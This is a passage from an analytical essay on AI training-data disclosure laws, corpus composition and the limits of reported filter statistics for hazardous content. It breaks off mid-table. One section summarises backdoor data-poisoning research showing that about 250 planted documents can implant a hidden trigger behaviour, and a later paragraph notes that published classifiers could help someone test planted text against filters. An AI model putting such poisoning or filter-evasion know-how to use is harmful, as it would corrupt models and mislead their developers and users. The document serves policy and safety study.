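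xAI sued California's attorney general shortly before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argued that training datasets are valuable because they are secret and that forcing their disclosure is unconstitutional. It also claimed that the law violates its right to free speech.

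In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training-data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that he let the case proceed partly because the state hadn't ruled out enforcing the law against xAI, but found the trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). However, MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as seeing "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

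xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, filed a brief against its request in July (Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the case). The institute argues that governments should have considerable freedom to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. The outcome could affect future laws on hazardous content too. If a high-level summary turns out to be too intrusive, a state would find it even harder to require companies to report which dangerous subjects their data covers.

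### Three gaps between these laws and their goals

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that disclosure laws fail in three ways. They describe a specification gap between a law's goal and the information needed to achieve it, an enforcement gap between what a law requires and what anyone checks, and an impact gap between publishing information and changing what companies do.

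To show the specification gap, Shen and colleagues list the goals that people have for data transparency and match each one with the least disclosure that would serve it. A description is enough to learn whether a company used personal data at all, but people need a membership lookup to learn whether their own name is in the data. Judging whether the data represent society requires a large random sample or the full dataset. They found no law that requires membership lookups.

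Their list has no row for hazardous text. By the same reasoning, a lookup would be enough to check whether the data contains a dangerous document that an investigator already has, but finding unknown ones would require a search. The EU and California laws require only descriptions of the data, which allow neither a lookup nor a search.

Shen and colleagues point out that developers can train a model to avoid dangerous answers even if its data are flawed, so knowing about the data isn't enough to predict how the model will behave. Their point is valid for the model's behaviour, but not for what it has learned.

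American food labels, which inspired the Dataset Nutrition Label, show how hard disclosure rules can be to enforce. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products and found that 48 percent misreported their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up on random testing, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court orders against misleading labels. Checking a description of trillions of tokens is much harder than measuring the vitamins in a can of soup, and an outsider with access only to the finished model can rarely prove that a company left something out.

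The EU has a responsible agency and large fines, but California's AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect any cases to come under the state's general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private citizens would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure itself. A copyright lawsuit over an honest disclosure would be far more expensive than either kind of case.

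The effect of a disclosure depends partly on whether readers can understand it and whether they have alternatives. If every good model were trained on the same web pages, customers who objected to those pages would have no good model to switch to. Companies can also respond in unhelpful ways. After US law began requiring food makers to declare sesame, some added it to more products, since declaring it was safer than guaranteeing its absence.

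A question about hazardous content could have the same problem. If a law required companies to state whether their training data contains such material, the safe answer would be "yes", which would almost certainly be true for every model trained on a web crawl, so readers would learn nothing from it. They would learn more if companies had to name, in broad terms, the subjects they tried to remove and report how well the filter worked in tests.

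Shen and colleagues recommend laws with clear goals, a standard format and a role for intermediaries, such as researchers and journalists, who can interpret documents that ordinary readers won't interpret themselves. The AI Accountability Lab already does this for the EU summaries, and few people would otherwise know that companies had answered a question about web domains without naming any.

### Judging the laws by what they do for copyright holders

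Defenders of these laws can reasonably object that the laws were never meant to address dangerous knowledge. The AI Act's preamble explicitly mentions copyright holders, and CSPLA (2024), a French advisory body on copyright, treats the training-data summary and the Act's separate requirement for a copyright policy as serving the same objective. The Act addresses dangerous abilities elsewhere, by requiring makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. Testing a model for a dangerous ability is also a more direct way to find it than reading about the model's data.

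This is largely persuasive, but the Commission included research into risks and harms among the summary's purposes, and so far the summary serves that purpose poorly.

The summaries also serve copyright holders poorly. A newspaper publisher reading OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra would learn that the company used some of Common Crawl and crawled "community and general-interest sites", but not whether the publisher's own articles were included. The summary does name OpenAI's crawler, which is enough for the publisher to block it in future. The lab found that Mistral's summaries omitted even the crawler's name.

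Much of this is a compliance problem that the AI Office has the power to correct. If it insisted that companies name the domains they crawled and the Common Crawl snapshots they used, publishers would benefit most. Researchers looking for hazardous content would benefit a little. If they knew the address of a dangerous page, they could check whether it was in a snapshot the company had used, but not whether it had survived the filters.

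## What sources and proportions allow a reader to infer

Most of what developers publish about a corpus, whether in a datasheet or an EU summary, is a list of sources with some sizes. A reader may want to infer from this list that a particular text or subject is in the corpus, that it is missing, or that there is a certain amount of it. Each conclusion needs different evidence, so a description that supports one may not help with the others.

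### Inferring that something is present

A reader who knows that a corpus includes an entire named collection can infer some of the corpus's contents without opening it. The Pile includes every article that was in PubMed Central in June 2020, and PubMed Central has many virology papers, so the Pile contains virology papers. The same inference works for any subject that biomedical researchers write about in open journals.

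A reader can't infer that a document is in the corpus from its source alone when the corpus includes only part of that source. Biderman and colleagues took only the background sections of patents and only Stack Exchange answers with at least three upvotes. They discarded any research preprint that their software couldn't convert. From GitHub, they selected small repositories and files under 100 kilobytes, then used 95 GiB of the resulting 600 GiB. A file that met both conditions therefore had about a one in six chance of being included.

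A web crawl is even weaker evidence of what a dataset contains. A reader can safely assume that 55 million web pages include some about football, but not that they include any about a little-known subject. The Pile's makers processed about 0.6 percent of the available Common Crawl files and kept about 24 percent of the documents, so a page that the crawler had stored once had roughly a 1 in 700 chance of reaching the Pile. If the archive had 1,000 such pages on an obscure subject, and the filter treated them like any other pages, the Pile would contain one or two of them on average, with a 24 percent chance of containing none.

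If the archive held 5,000 pages on a subject, the chance that the dataset included none of them would be below 0.1 percent. A reader who knew how many pages the archive held on a subject could therefore sometimes infer that the subject was present in the dataset. But Common Crawl doesn't publish counts for obscure subjects, and the filter probably didn't treat all subjects alike.

### Inferring that something is absent

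To conclude that a subject is missing from a corpus, a reader has to know the limits of every source. A few sources have clear limits. The Pile includes 1,014,997 documents of maths problems that a DeepMind program generated on topics such as algebra and probability, and none of them will discuss a virus. But they are only 0.5 percent of the Pile's documents. The reader would also have to rule out viruses in each of the other 21 sources, and for most of them that isn't possible.

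Dates also limit what a corpus can contain. The Pile includes 28,602 books from before 1919, which can't describe penicillin, discovered in 1928, unless a later editor added a note. Collection ended in September 2020, so the corpus has no text about later events.

Text labeled "synthetic" is limited in topic if it comes from a program that generates only arithmetic, but not if a language model wrote it, because the model can write about anything it learned from its own training data.

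Searching a corpus's text is a much better test of whether something is absent than reading its documentation. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) tested which of a large set of trivia questions the Pile could answer. They searched for documents that contained both the answer and the question's key terms, and had a language model read up to 100 of them. If none answered the question, the model also read the ten passages closest to the question in meaning. The final test set has 10,672 questions with an answer in the Pile and 594 without one, and a reader could not have identified those 594 from the datasheet.

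Even this is not quite proof, because student annotators agreed with the language model's judgements 82.8 percent of the time, and the Pile may well contain answers to some of the 594 questions. Testing a finished model is a less reliable guide to what the corpus contains. Kusuma and colleagues checked an earlier method that classed a question as unanswerable if the model couldn't reliably get it right, and found that the Pile contained answers to 94.7 percent of those questions.

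### The arithmetic of rare documents

Amounts are usually described as proportions, which are too coarse for rare content. If the Pile's makers had reported every subject's share to the nearest 0.01 percent, each step would be about 21,100 of its 211,043,181 documents. A subject with 100 documents would make up about 0.00005 percent and round to zero, as would a subject with 10,000.

Newer corpora make this worse. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed all the text for Olmo 3's pretraining and two later stages, which they put at 7.4 trillion tokens. The table assumes that this text has 840 tokens per document, the average for web documents in the Olmo 3 pool.

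| Quantity | The Pile | Olmo 3 training text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent of the corpus | 21,100 documents | 880,000 documents |
| 100 documents as a share | 0.00005% | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 documents as a share | 0.0005% | 0.00001% |

A source's share also depends on whether it is measured in documents or text. PubMed Central is 1.5 percent of the Pile's documents but 11 percent of its text, because scientific papers are long. Books3 is 0.09 percent of the documents and 12 percent of the text. A hundred biomedical papers have about as much text as 750 average documents, but that is still only 0.0004 percent of the corpus.

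A reader might estimate how much text there is on a subject from how well known it is. Mozafari and colleagues' results can be used to check this. They took random samples of people, places, organisations, artworks and products from Wikidata, a public database, and counted how often each name occurred in the Olmo text. For the 200 most mentioned and 200 least mentioned of each type, they compared the number of mentions with the number of visits to the Wikipedia page. The rank correlation averaged 0.76, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

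The figure was 0.10 among the 200 least mentioned names. Fame is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a corpus has more text about a national capital than about a village, but almost useless for comparing two villages. The 0.76 is probably too high, since the researchers left out the names in the middle, which are harder to rank.

### Lists of the largest domains

A list of a corpus's largest domains omits small sites. For a crawl with as many domains as Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot, the EU template's list of the top 10 percent would name 3.3 million domains and omit 29.8 million. The average site in that snapshot has 65 pages, or 0.000003 percent of the total.

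Small sites can still add up to a lot of text. If the listed domains supplied 95 percent of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the unlisted ones would supply 500 billion, more than three times as much as all of C4. An obscure page on a personal site would most likely be in the unlisted part.

A reader who finds a site on the list can conclude that the company collected some of its pages. The reader may not learn much about what those pages cover, since a single domain can host millions of unrelated blogs. If the site isn't on the list, the reader learns only that it wasn't among the largest. A complete list would let the reader rule out any unlisted site as a source, but listed sites could still contain copies of its pages.

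### Whether a few hundred documents can matter

Text that makes up only 0.00005 percent of a corpus can still affect a model, so it shouldn't be ignored just because there is so little of it. The best-known evidence for this comes from research on data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, investigated how many documents an outsider would have to add to a pretraining corpus to give a model a hidden behaviour. In the main experiments, the behaviour was to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and write normally otherwise.

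The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 added documents, and they trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

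The behaviour did not appear with 100 documents. With 250, it appeared to a similar degree in every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

They found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German, which they taught to a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. Success depended mainly on the number of added documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. More training on ordinary text gradually weakened the behaviour.

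A fixed number of poisoned documents had a similar effect even as their share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20. A proportion would therefore be a misleading measure of this risk, however precisely a developer reported it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, almost anyone can create such documents because models train on public text from the internet.

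Souly and colleagues describe the behaviours they tested as a narrow subset. They didn't test whether these behaviours would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. In its announcement of the study, Anthropic limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

The study also doesn't show that a model learns ordinary facts from 250 documents. All the added documents taught the same reaction to the same phrase, and the researchers tested the models with that phrase. Writers state an ordinary fact in many ways, often in passing, and people ask about it in words the model may never have seen.

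### How often a fact has to recur

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, 2026) tested this more directly by inventing 2,048 facts, for example that a fictional company sells silver-plated bicycles. Because the facts were new, the researchers knew exactly how often each one occurred in training. They added documents to the pretraining text that stated each fact in varied wording, then gave the models multiple-choice questions about the facts.

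Models with 360 million parameters scored at about chance on facts that were not in their training data. Their accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off around 1,000. The figure of 300 is close to the 250 documents in the poisoning study, probably by coincidence. The models were small, had trained on only about 7 billion tokens, and had to recognise a single fact among several options. To learn a specialist subject, a model would need enough exposure to each of its many facts.

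Still, the numbers are small compared with the size of a corpus. If a fact had to occur in 1,000 documents, those would be 0.0005 percent of the Pile. A developer could report every subject to the nearest 0.01 percent without revealing whether 10 or 1,000 documents contained a fact.

The language of the documents matters too. Gaber and colleagues found that, in an English–Arabic model, exposure to a fact in one language helped the model answer questions in the other only 0.9 percent as much as exposure in the language of the question. In a 7-billion-parameter model the figure was 5.9 percent, so 100 Arabic documents would help an English-speaking user about as much as six English ones. A subject's total across all languages could therefore greatly overstate how much of that material the model can use in any one language.

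In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) took questions from two standard tests and counted the pages that contained each answer in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 97,230,848 educational web pages. Models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with 51 or more such pages as on questions with one to five. The true counts may be higher, since the researchers checked only the first 100 search results for each question.

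The models often failed to answer questions even when the corpus contained the answer. Of such questions that people had typed into Google, models with 2.2 billion parameters answered about a quarter correctly. Models with 561 million parameters answered almost none, however common the answer was.

Model size and the amount of text both matter, and Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimate how they combine. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50, and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, they fitted this formula:

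quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants that the researchers estimated from the results. The function σ turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Because of the logarithms, going from 100 works to 1,000 adds as much to the sum as going from 100,000 to a million. In the middle of the range, ten times as many works raised the score by about 0.08, and in the Llama family, ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22.

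The two factors together explain about 60 percent of the variation between the scores. Smith and colleagues also had to use the number of scholarly works as a stand-in for the amount of training text, which they couldn't count for most of the models. But if the formula is roughly right, a reader who knew exactly how much text a corpus had on a topic would still need to know the model's size to predict what it could recall.

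The amount needed can also change during training. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on web text but gave them no training on predicting countries' capitals. They then added that training at different points. Near the end of the run, the models reached the target score with 1.8 and 1.1 percent of the tokens that a model starting from scratch needed. Two checkpoints earlier, they had needed 15 and 22 percent. False pairings of countries and capitals took 12 times as many tokens to learn as true ones, so the models had probably picked up something about the real capitals from the rest of the text.

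In a separate experiment, Marosi and Antal trained models on chess games in which nobody ever gave check, a threat to the king that the opponent must answer at once. When these models first encountered a check, they ranked the move the player made above all other legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models trained on ordinary games. The models trained without checks were worse at telling legal moves from illegal ones, but they had clearly learned much of the skill from other positions. So even a reader who established that a corpus contained nothing on a subject could not rule out that the model had learned about it from other material.

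## What a description of a filter says about the text that remains

A list of sources doesn't show what the developer removed before training. Most developers also document their filtering, with anything from a single sentence to published software. How much a reader can learn from this depends on what the filter examines, and most common filters don't examine a page's subject.

### Filters by address, form and vocabulary

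Filtering by address list removes pages from listed sites, usually to exclude pornography. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb's filtering begins with a list of adult sites. Dataset makers generally name the list they used, and some lists are public. A reader with the list can conclude that the corpus has no pages collected from those addresses, although copies of the same text from other sites may remain.

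Text from an excluded site can also enter a corpus through a separate dataset. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes the corpus for an open multilingual model. The developers dropped web pages from philpapers.org, a philosophy archive, because they already had a separate dataset from that site. To respect copyright opt-outs, they also dropped pages from any site that had no robots.txt file in July 2024 or whose file blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Small personal sites probably lack the file more often than company sites do, so this rule may have removed a lot of obscure text.

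Text heuristics are rules about form, such as the length of a page, its share of symbols or its number of common words. Dataset makers often publish them in full, since many reuse the same few sets. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of resistance to AI, measured how many Common Crawl pages survive two pipelines made up largely of such rules. Of the pages that passed a language check, FineWeb's pipeline kept 33.2 percent and C4's kept 46.8 percent. A reader can conclude that the remaining pages mostly look like ordinary prose, but not that they avoid dangerous subjects, because the rules check only form.

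A blocklist filters documents by the individual words they contain. C4's list of obscene words also removed many medical and legal pages, and the Lucie developers reused C4's rules, including that list. If one listed word is enough to remove a document, a reader with the list knows that none of those words remain in the listed spelling. Some blocklists are less strict. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from biology papers on subjects open to misuse. It flagged only documents that contained at least two of these terms, so a document with one would stay in the corpus.

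### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier scores each page so that a corpus's makers can keep the highest-scoring ones. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality narrowly, as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, which is itself a proxy for test scores. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), FineWeb-Edu's makers trained a model on 450,000 Llama 3 ratings of web pages' educational value, on a scale from 0 to 5.

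Dataset makers usually publish the kind of examples they trained the classifier on, the threshold and the amount of text they kept. Raising the minimum score from 2 to 3 reduces what remains of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens from 5.4 trillion (36 percent) to 1.3 trillion (9 percent).

The examples used to train a filter are a poor guide to the text that remains. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that this kind of filtering works by discarding bad pages, and that the pages it keeps don't particularly resemble the examples of good text. In one experiment, the good examples were shorter than the ordinary web text, and the classifier learned to score short passages highly. A reader who knew only which examples the makers had used would not have predicted this.

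Hazardous technical writing may do well under a quality filter. A scientific paper can be clear, accurate and instructive whether or not its subject is dangerous, and those are the qualities that many of these classifiers reward. No published study appears to have scored hazardous documents with the common classifiers and compared them with ordinary pages, so the evidence is indirect:

- *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) scored French medical pages with a rubric adapted from FineWeb-Edu's, partly to separate scientific reviews from promotional blog posts on the same subject. Its researchers consider the reviews much more valuable for medical training.
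- Li and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu was strongly concentrated on educational content and had the least varied subjects of the datasets they compared.
- *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, measured how four quality classifiers rank text that resembles test questions within a large web corpus. The classifier used for OLMo 2's web text stood out, and the developers argue that it will increase the share of leaked test questions in the data.

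The Gaperon experiment is the closest to a direct measurement. It shows that a quality filter can promote a rare kind of text that its makers did not want to promote. Repeating it with a vetted set of hazardous papers in place of test questions would show whether the filter also promotes those papers.

Such a filter could reduce the number of hazardous documents while increasing their share of the corpus. Suppose a billion documents include 100,000 on a dangerous technical subject, and the filter keeps 10 percent of all documents but 40 percent of those. The corpus would have 40,000 of them among 100 million documents, so their share would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,500. Documents on a subject that people discuss mainly in short, careless forum posts could fall in both number and share.

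A filter's results may also differ by language. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that FineWeb's educational classifier didn't carry over well to Portuguese, and describes training a new one. It also describes separate classifiers for science and for offensive content, built because language models rated documents inconsistently when asked about "quality" in general.

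### Classifiers for toxic and hazardous text

A toxicity classifier filters text by offensive language and tone. Dataset makers often disclose where the classifier's training examples came from, and some report the share of text it removed. A reader can conclude that insults and slurs are less common in the text that remains. Calm technical prose would probably pass, as it would with Dolma's filter.

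Some classifiers cover a wider range of harm, and their results are easy to mistake for a measurement of the corpus. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used one that scored documents for harm, with 5 as a severe score, and treated the 4.7 percent of documents that scored 3 or more as harmful. When the researchers checked 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, they confirmed only 2.7 percent as severe and found 61 percent to be benign. The false alarms included source code and chemical safety data sheets.

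The researchers chose a low threshold on purpose. They kept the flagged documents and attached a written reflection to them, so a false alarm did little damage. They also acknowledge that they checked only flagged documents, so they don't know how many harmful ones the classifier missed. The 4.7 percent figure therefore probably overestimates the share of harmful text, but nobody can tell by how much.

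Of these filters, only a classifier for hazardous subjects selects text for the dangerous knowledge it may contain. Companies that use one seldom publish more than the subject area. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It describes six methods tested at Anthropic for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from matching names on a list to giving a large language model written instructions. If a developer used such a classifier, the corpus probably has less text on the subject than it did before filtering. How much is left depends on the classifier's recall.

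### Why the removal rate doesn't reveal what is left

The figure that makers publish most often is the removal rate, the share of all documents that a filter removed. Four quantities determine it. Let N be the number of documents before filtering, p the share of them on the targeted subject and r the filter's recall. Let f be its false-positive rate, the share of all other documents that it removes by mistake. The filter removes Npr targeted documents and N(1 − p)f others, so:

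removal rate = pr + (1 − p)f

targeted documents left = Np(1 − r)

A hypothetical corpus has a billion documents, of which 100,000 (1 in 10,000) are on the targeted subject. The filter wrongly removes 8 percent of the rest.

| Recall | Targeted documents removed | Removal rate | Targeted documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99,000 | 8.01% | 1,000 |
| 95% | 95,000 | 8.01% | 5,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 8.00% | 50,000 |
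| 8% | 8,000 | 8.00% | 92,000 |
| 0% | 0 | 8.00% | 100,000 |

A filter with 95 percent recall leaves 5,000 targeted documents and one with 50 percent leaves 50,000, yet their removal rates differ by less than 0.01 percentage points. The row for 8 percent recall shows the result of removing documents at random. Even 5,000 documents is 20 times the number that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a simple behaviour in a model, although those documents all taught the same thing.

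A reader who knew p and f could in principle calculate the recall from the removal rate, but this would require an impossibly accurate value of f. In the invented corpus, an error of 0.005 percentage points in f would change the calculated recall by 50 percentage points.

The removal rate still indicates how much harmless text the filter removed. In the 95 percent case, only about one in 840 of the removed documents was on the targeted subject. A very low removal rate can also prove that a filter missed a lot, if the reader knows roughly how common the subject is. If the filter had removed only 1 document in 100,000 from the invented corpus, it could not have caught more than a tenth of the targeted ones.

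### Why recall is hard to measure

Measuring a filter's recall requires documents that someone has already identified as the kind it should remove. These examples reflect the hazards that person had in mind and may not resemble the documents in the corpus.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled data, so they generated synthetic documents. They prompted one version of Claude to answer ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version without the usual refusals to answer questions from a test of hazardous knowledge. On these documents, the large model with written instructions had an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller trained classifier had 0.94. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged documents that are on the target. With an F1 of 0.96, recall could be anywhere from 92 to 100 percent, so between zero and about 7,700 targeted documents would remain in the invented corpus.

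The ranking did not hold up on real data. Because the large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, Chen and colleagues tried it in a two-step filter with the smaller classifier. Models trained on the filtered text answered hazardous questions slightly better than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that the synthetic documents differed too much from real ones. They also read samples of the real documents that their chosen classifier had flagged and found the flags correct, but this doesn't measure what the classifier missed.

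O'Brien and colleagues report one of the few published recall figures for hazardous text, but the figure depends on the examples used to measure it. They took biology papers and, to add variety, had a language model rewrite them as articles, lectures and exams. Their blocklist's recall was 98.02 percent on the papers and rewrites together, and 98.21 percent when they added web pages that another model had labelled.

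However, they had taken those web pages from documents that the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. Assuming that it caught all 1,027 targeted web pages in the test set gives exactly the second figure. The published recall is therefore informative about scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, but not about ordinary web pages. O'Brien and colleagues write that they didn't measure their filters on the actual training data because labelling enough of it would be very difficult. They infer high recall from the trained models' poor results on a test of the subject.

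Error rates can change a lot between a test set and a corpus. The published figures for the test set of papers and rewrites imply that the blocklist wrongly flagged about 53 percent of off-target documents. In the main training corpus, it flagged 8.42 percent of all documents. The difference is unsurprising, since the test set was full of ordinary biology, unlike the web, but recall could also differ between the test set and the corpus.

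Language has a similar effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained their second filter, a classifier that reviews what the blocklist flags, only on English text. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 targeted documents in the invented corpus are in languages that a filter can't handle, and that it catches 95 percent of the rest. It would leave 4,500 English documents and 10,000 others. Its maker could truthfully report 95 percent recall on an English test set, but the actual recall would be 85.5 percent, and the 14,500 remaining documents would be nearly three times the 5,000 a reader would expect.

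A filter can also miss a whole branch of a subject that its test set doesn't include. *DETER* (2026), a study that uses medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, points out that the documents a classifier misses stay available for ordinary training. Its researchers did not vary the classifier's quality, and they list missed branches as an unresolved question.

Recall measured on whole documents can overstate how much of the targeted text a filter removes. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models can learn a capability from short passages within longer documents. A filter that removes whole documents would have to discard a lot of harmless text to catch all of those passages. If the corpus's maker instead labels such documents as harmless, they don't count as misses, and a filter with 100 percent recall would still leave the passages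 in the corpus.

A more direct method is to read a random sample of the text that remains. In the invented corpus, the filter with 50 percent recall leaves about one targeted document in every 18,400. Reviewers would have to read about 55,000 documents for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At 150 documents a day, that would take one person about a year and a half, which a large company could easily afford. The reviewers would need enough expertise to recognise the target, and finding one or two documents would give only a rough estimate. They could find more with the same effort by concentrating on documents that scored just below the threshold, but they would learn little about those the classifier wrongly scored as completely safe.

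### What an informative description would contain

A reader could estimate what a filter left behind from a description with these details:

- The target, defined well enough that two experts would usually agree on whether a document belongs to it.
- The threshold and the removal rate it produced. When O'Brien and colleagues raised their classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, the share of documents removed from the last stage of their training data fell from about 5 percent to 2 percent.
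- The test set, including who labelled it, what kinds of document it contains and whether any of them came from a pool that the filter had already flagged.
- The recall, with its margin of error. A filter that catches 95 of 100 examples could easily have a true recall of 89 or 98 percent.
- The languages that the filter covers and the recall in each one that the developer tested.

The margin of error accounts only for random variation in the sample. Whether the test documents resemble the corpus is a larger uncertainty, which the dataset's maker should describe separately. To estimate how many target documents remain, the maker would also have to estimate how common they were before filtering.

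Some people may object that this much detail could guide misuse. A complete blocklist for a dangerous subject is a list of useful search terms. Someone planting text in a corpus could use the published classifier to check that the text would pass the filter. Readers could also use the recall figures for each subject to infer which kind of dangerous knowledge a model is most likely to have.

These are good reasons to withhold the word list, the classifier and the figures for individual subjects, but they don't apply to most of the details above. A threshold is useless without the classifier, and the broad target, the size and origin of the test set, the overall recall and the languages covered would be of very little help to someone planning harm.

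Outside experts could check the more sensitive details in private. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a similar arrangement with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency could not share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so Anthropic ran hundreds of invented prompts through its classifier and the agency checked the results against the correct labels. That classifier screens users' prompts rather than training data, and invented examples have the weakness that Chen and colleagues found. Still, the arrangement gave an outside party a reason to trust the classifier without making the details public.

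### Filter statements in 2026 system cards

A system card is a document a company publishes with a model to describe the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Google calls its versions model cards. Recent cards describe filtering very briefly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering the training data, which OpenAI did "through our data processing pipeline, including to reduce personal information". It names no other target. OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework, but the section on data doesn't mention text about cyberattacks. The overview partly attributes the model's better alignment to changes in the composition of the pretraining data, which the section on data doesn't describe either. In the EU summary for the same model, OpenAI entered "N/A" in the optional field for further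 information about data processing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 refers to "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". "Classification" could mean sorting pages by language, quality, subject or danger. The card has about a dozen pages on tests of the model's chemical and biological abilities, and Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known types of chemical or biological weapon. But the card gives almost no information about whether Anthropic tried to keep the relevant text out of the training data.

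Google's Gemini 3 Pro card names pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material. Some later cards contain no description of their own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for data processing, and its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers them to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card. These references at least confirm that the earlier description still applies, a step Islam and Zaman recommend.

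*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) states that Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and several categories of personal data, and that future filtering "will include tailored proactive detection for individual harms". This suggests that the current filter has no such detection, so a reader should assume that hazardous technical text passed through unless another step happened to remove it.

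Some of these statements name targets, but they include none of the other details listed above, such as thresholds, test sets, recall figures or languages. None names a hazardous subject as a target, although OpenAI had done so a year earlier. The card for its 2025 open-weight model, as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), describes filtering for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

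Stella Biderman, who worked on both the Pile's datasheet and *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that competition and copyright are the usual reasons companies are secretive about pretraining. Neither is a strong reason to withhold a filter's recall. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers published their threshold, their test method and a failed experiment, so the company evidently considered that much detail safe to release.

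## Training experiments and released models with filtered data

Hazardous documents that a filter missed are hard to count, but developers can measure the filter's effect on a model. They train two models of the same size on the same amount of text, filtering the text for only one, and give both the same test. If the models differ in nothing else, a large gap between their scores is probably due to the filter. Few groups have published such comparisons for hazardous knowledge, partly because each requires training an extra model.

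### Removing biology text from the training data

The most detailed comparison is in *Deep Ignorance*, the study whose blocklist had a published recall of about 98 percent. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion were web text from the DCLM corpus. The last 50 billion were half web text and half academic papers, Wikipedia articles, and collections of questions and instructions. The filter targeted biology that serves as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. This material is closely related to the dangerous kind but fairly harmless itself, so researchers can test for it openly.

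The filter's blocklist first clears most documents with almost no computation. A small language model then scores the flagged documents in chunks, and the filter rejects a document if any chunk scores above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues trained the language model on 198,184 labelled documents so that the filter would keep ordinary biology documents that happen to contain blocklisted terms.

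A cruder version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged. It removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million of 410 million. In the last stage of training, the blocklist alone removed 9.36 percent of documents, and the blocklist and classifier together removed 4.96 percent. The filtered models trained on some documents more than once to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens.

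Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the text took 0.83 percent as much computation as training one model. The filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Models can use shortcuts to raise their scores on this test. For example, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. They also made a fill-in version, in which the model never sees the options together and they check which answer it rates as most likely.

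| Filter for the first 500 billion tokens | Filter for the last 50 billion | Multiple choice | Fill-in | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
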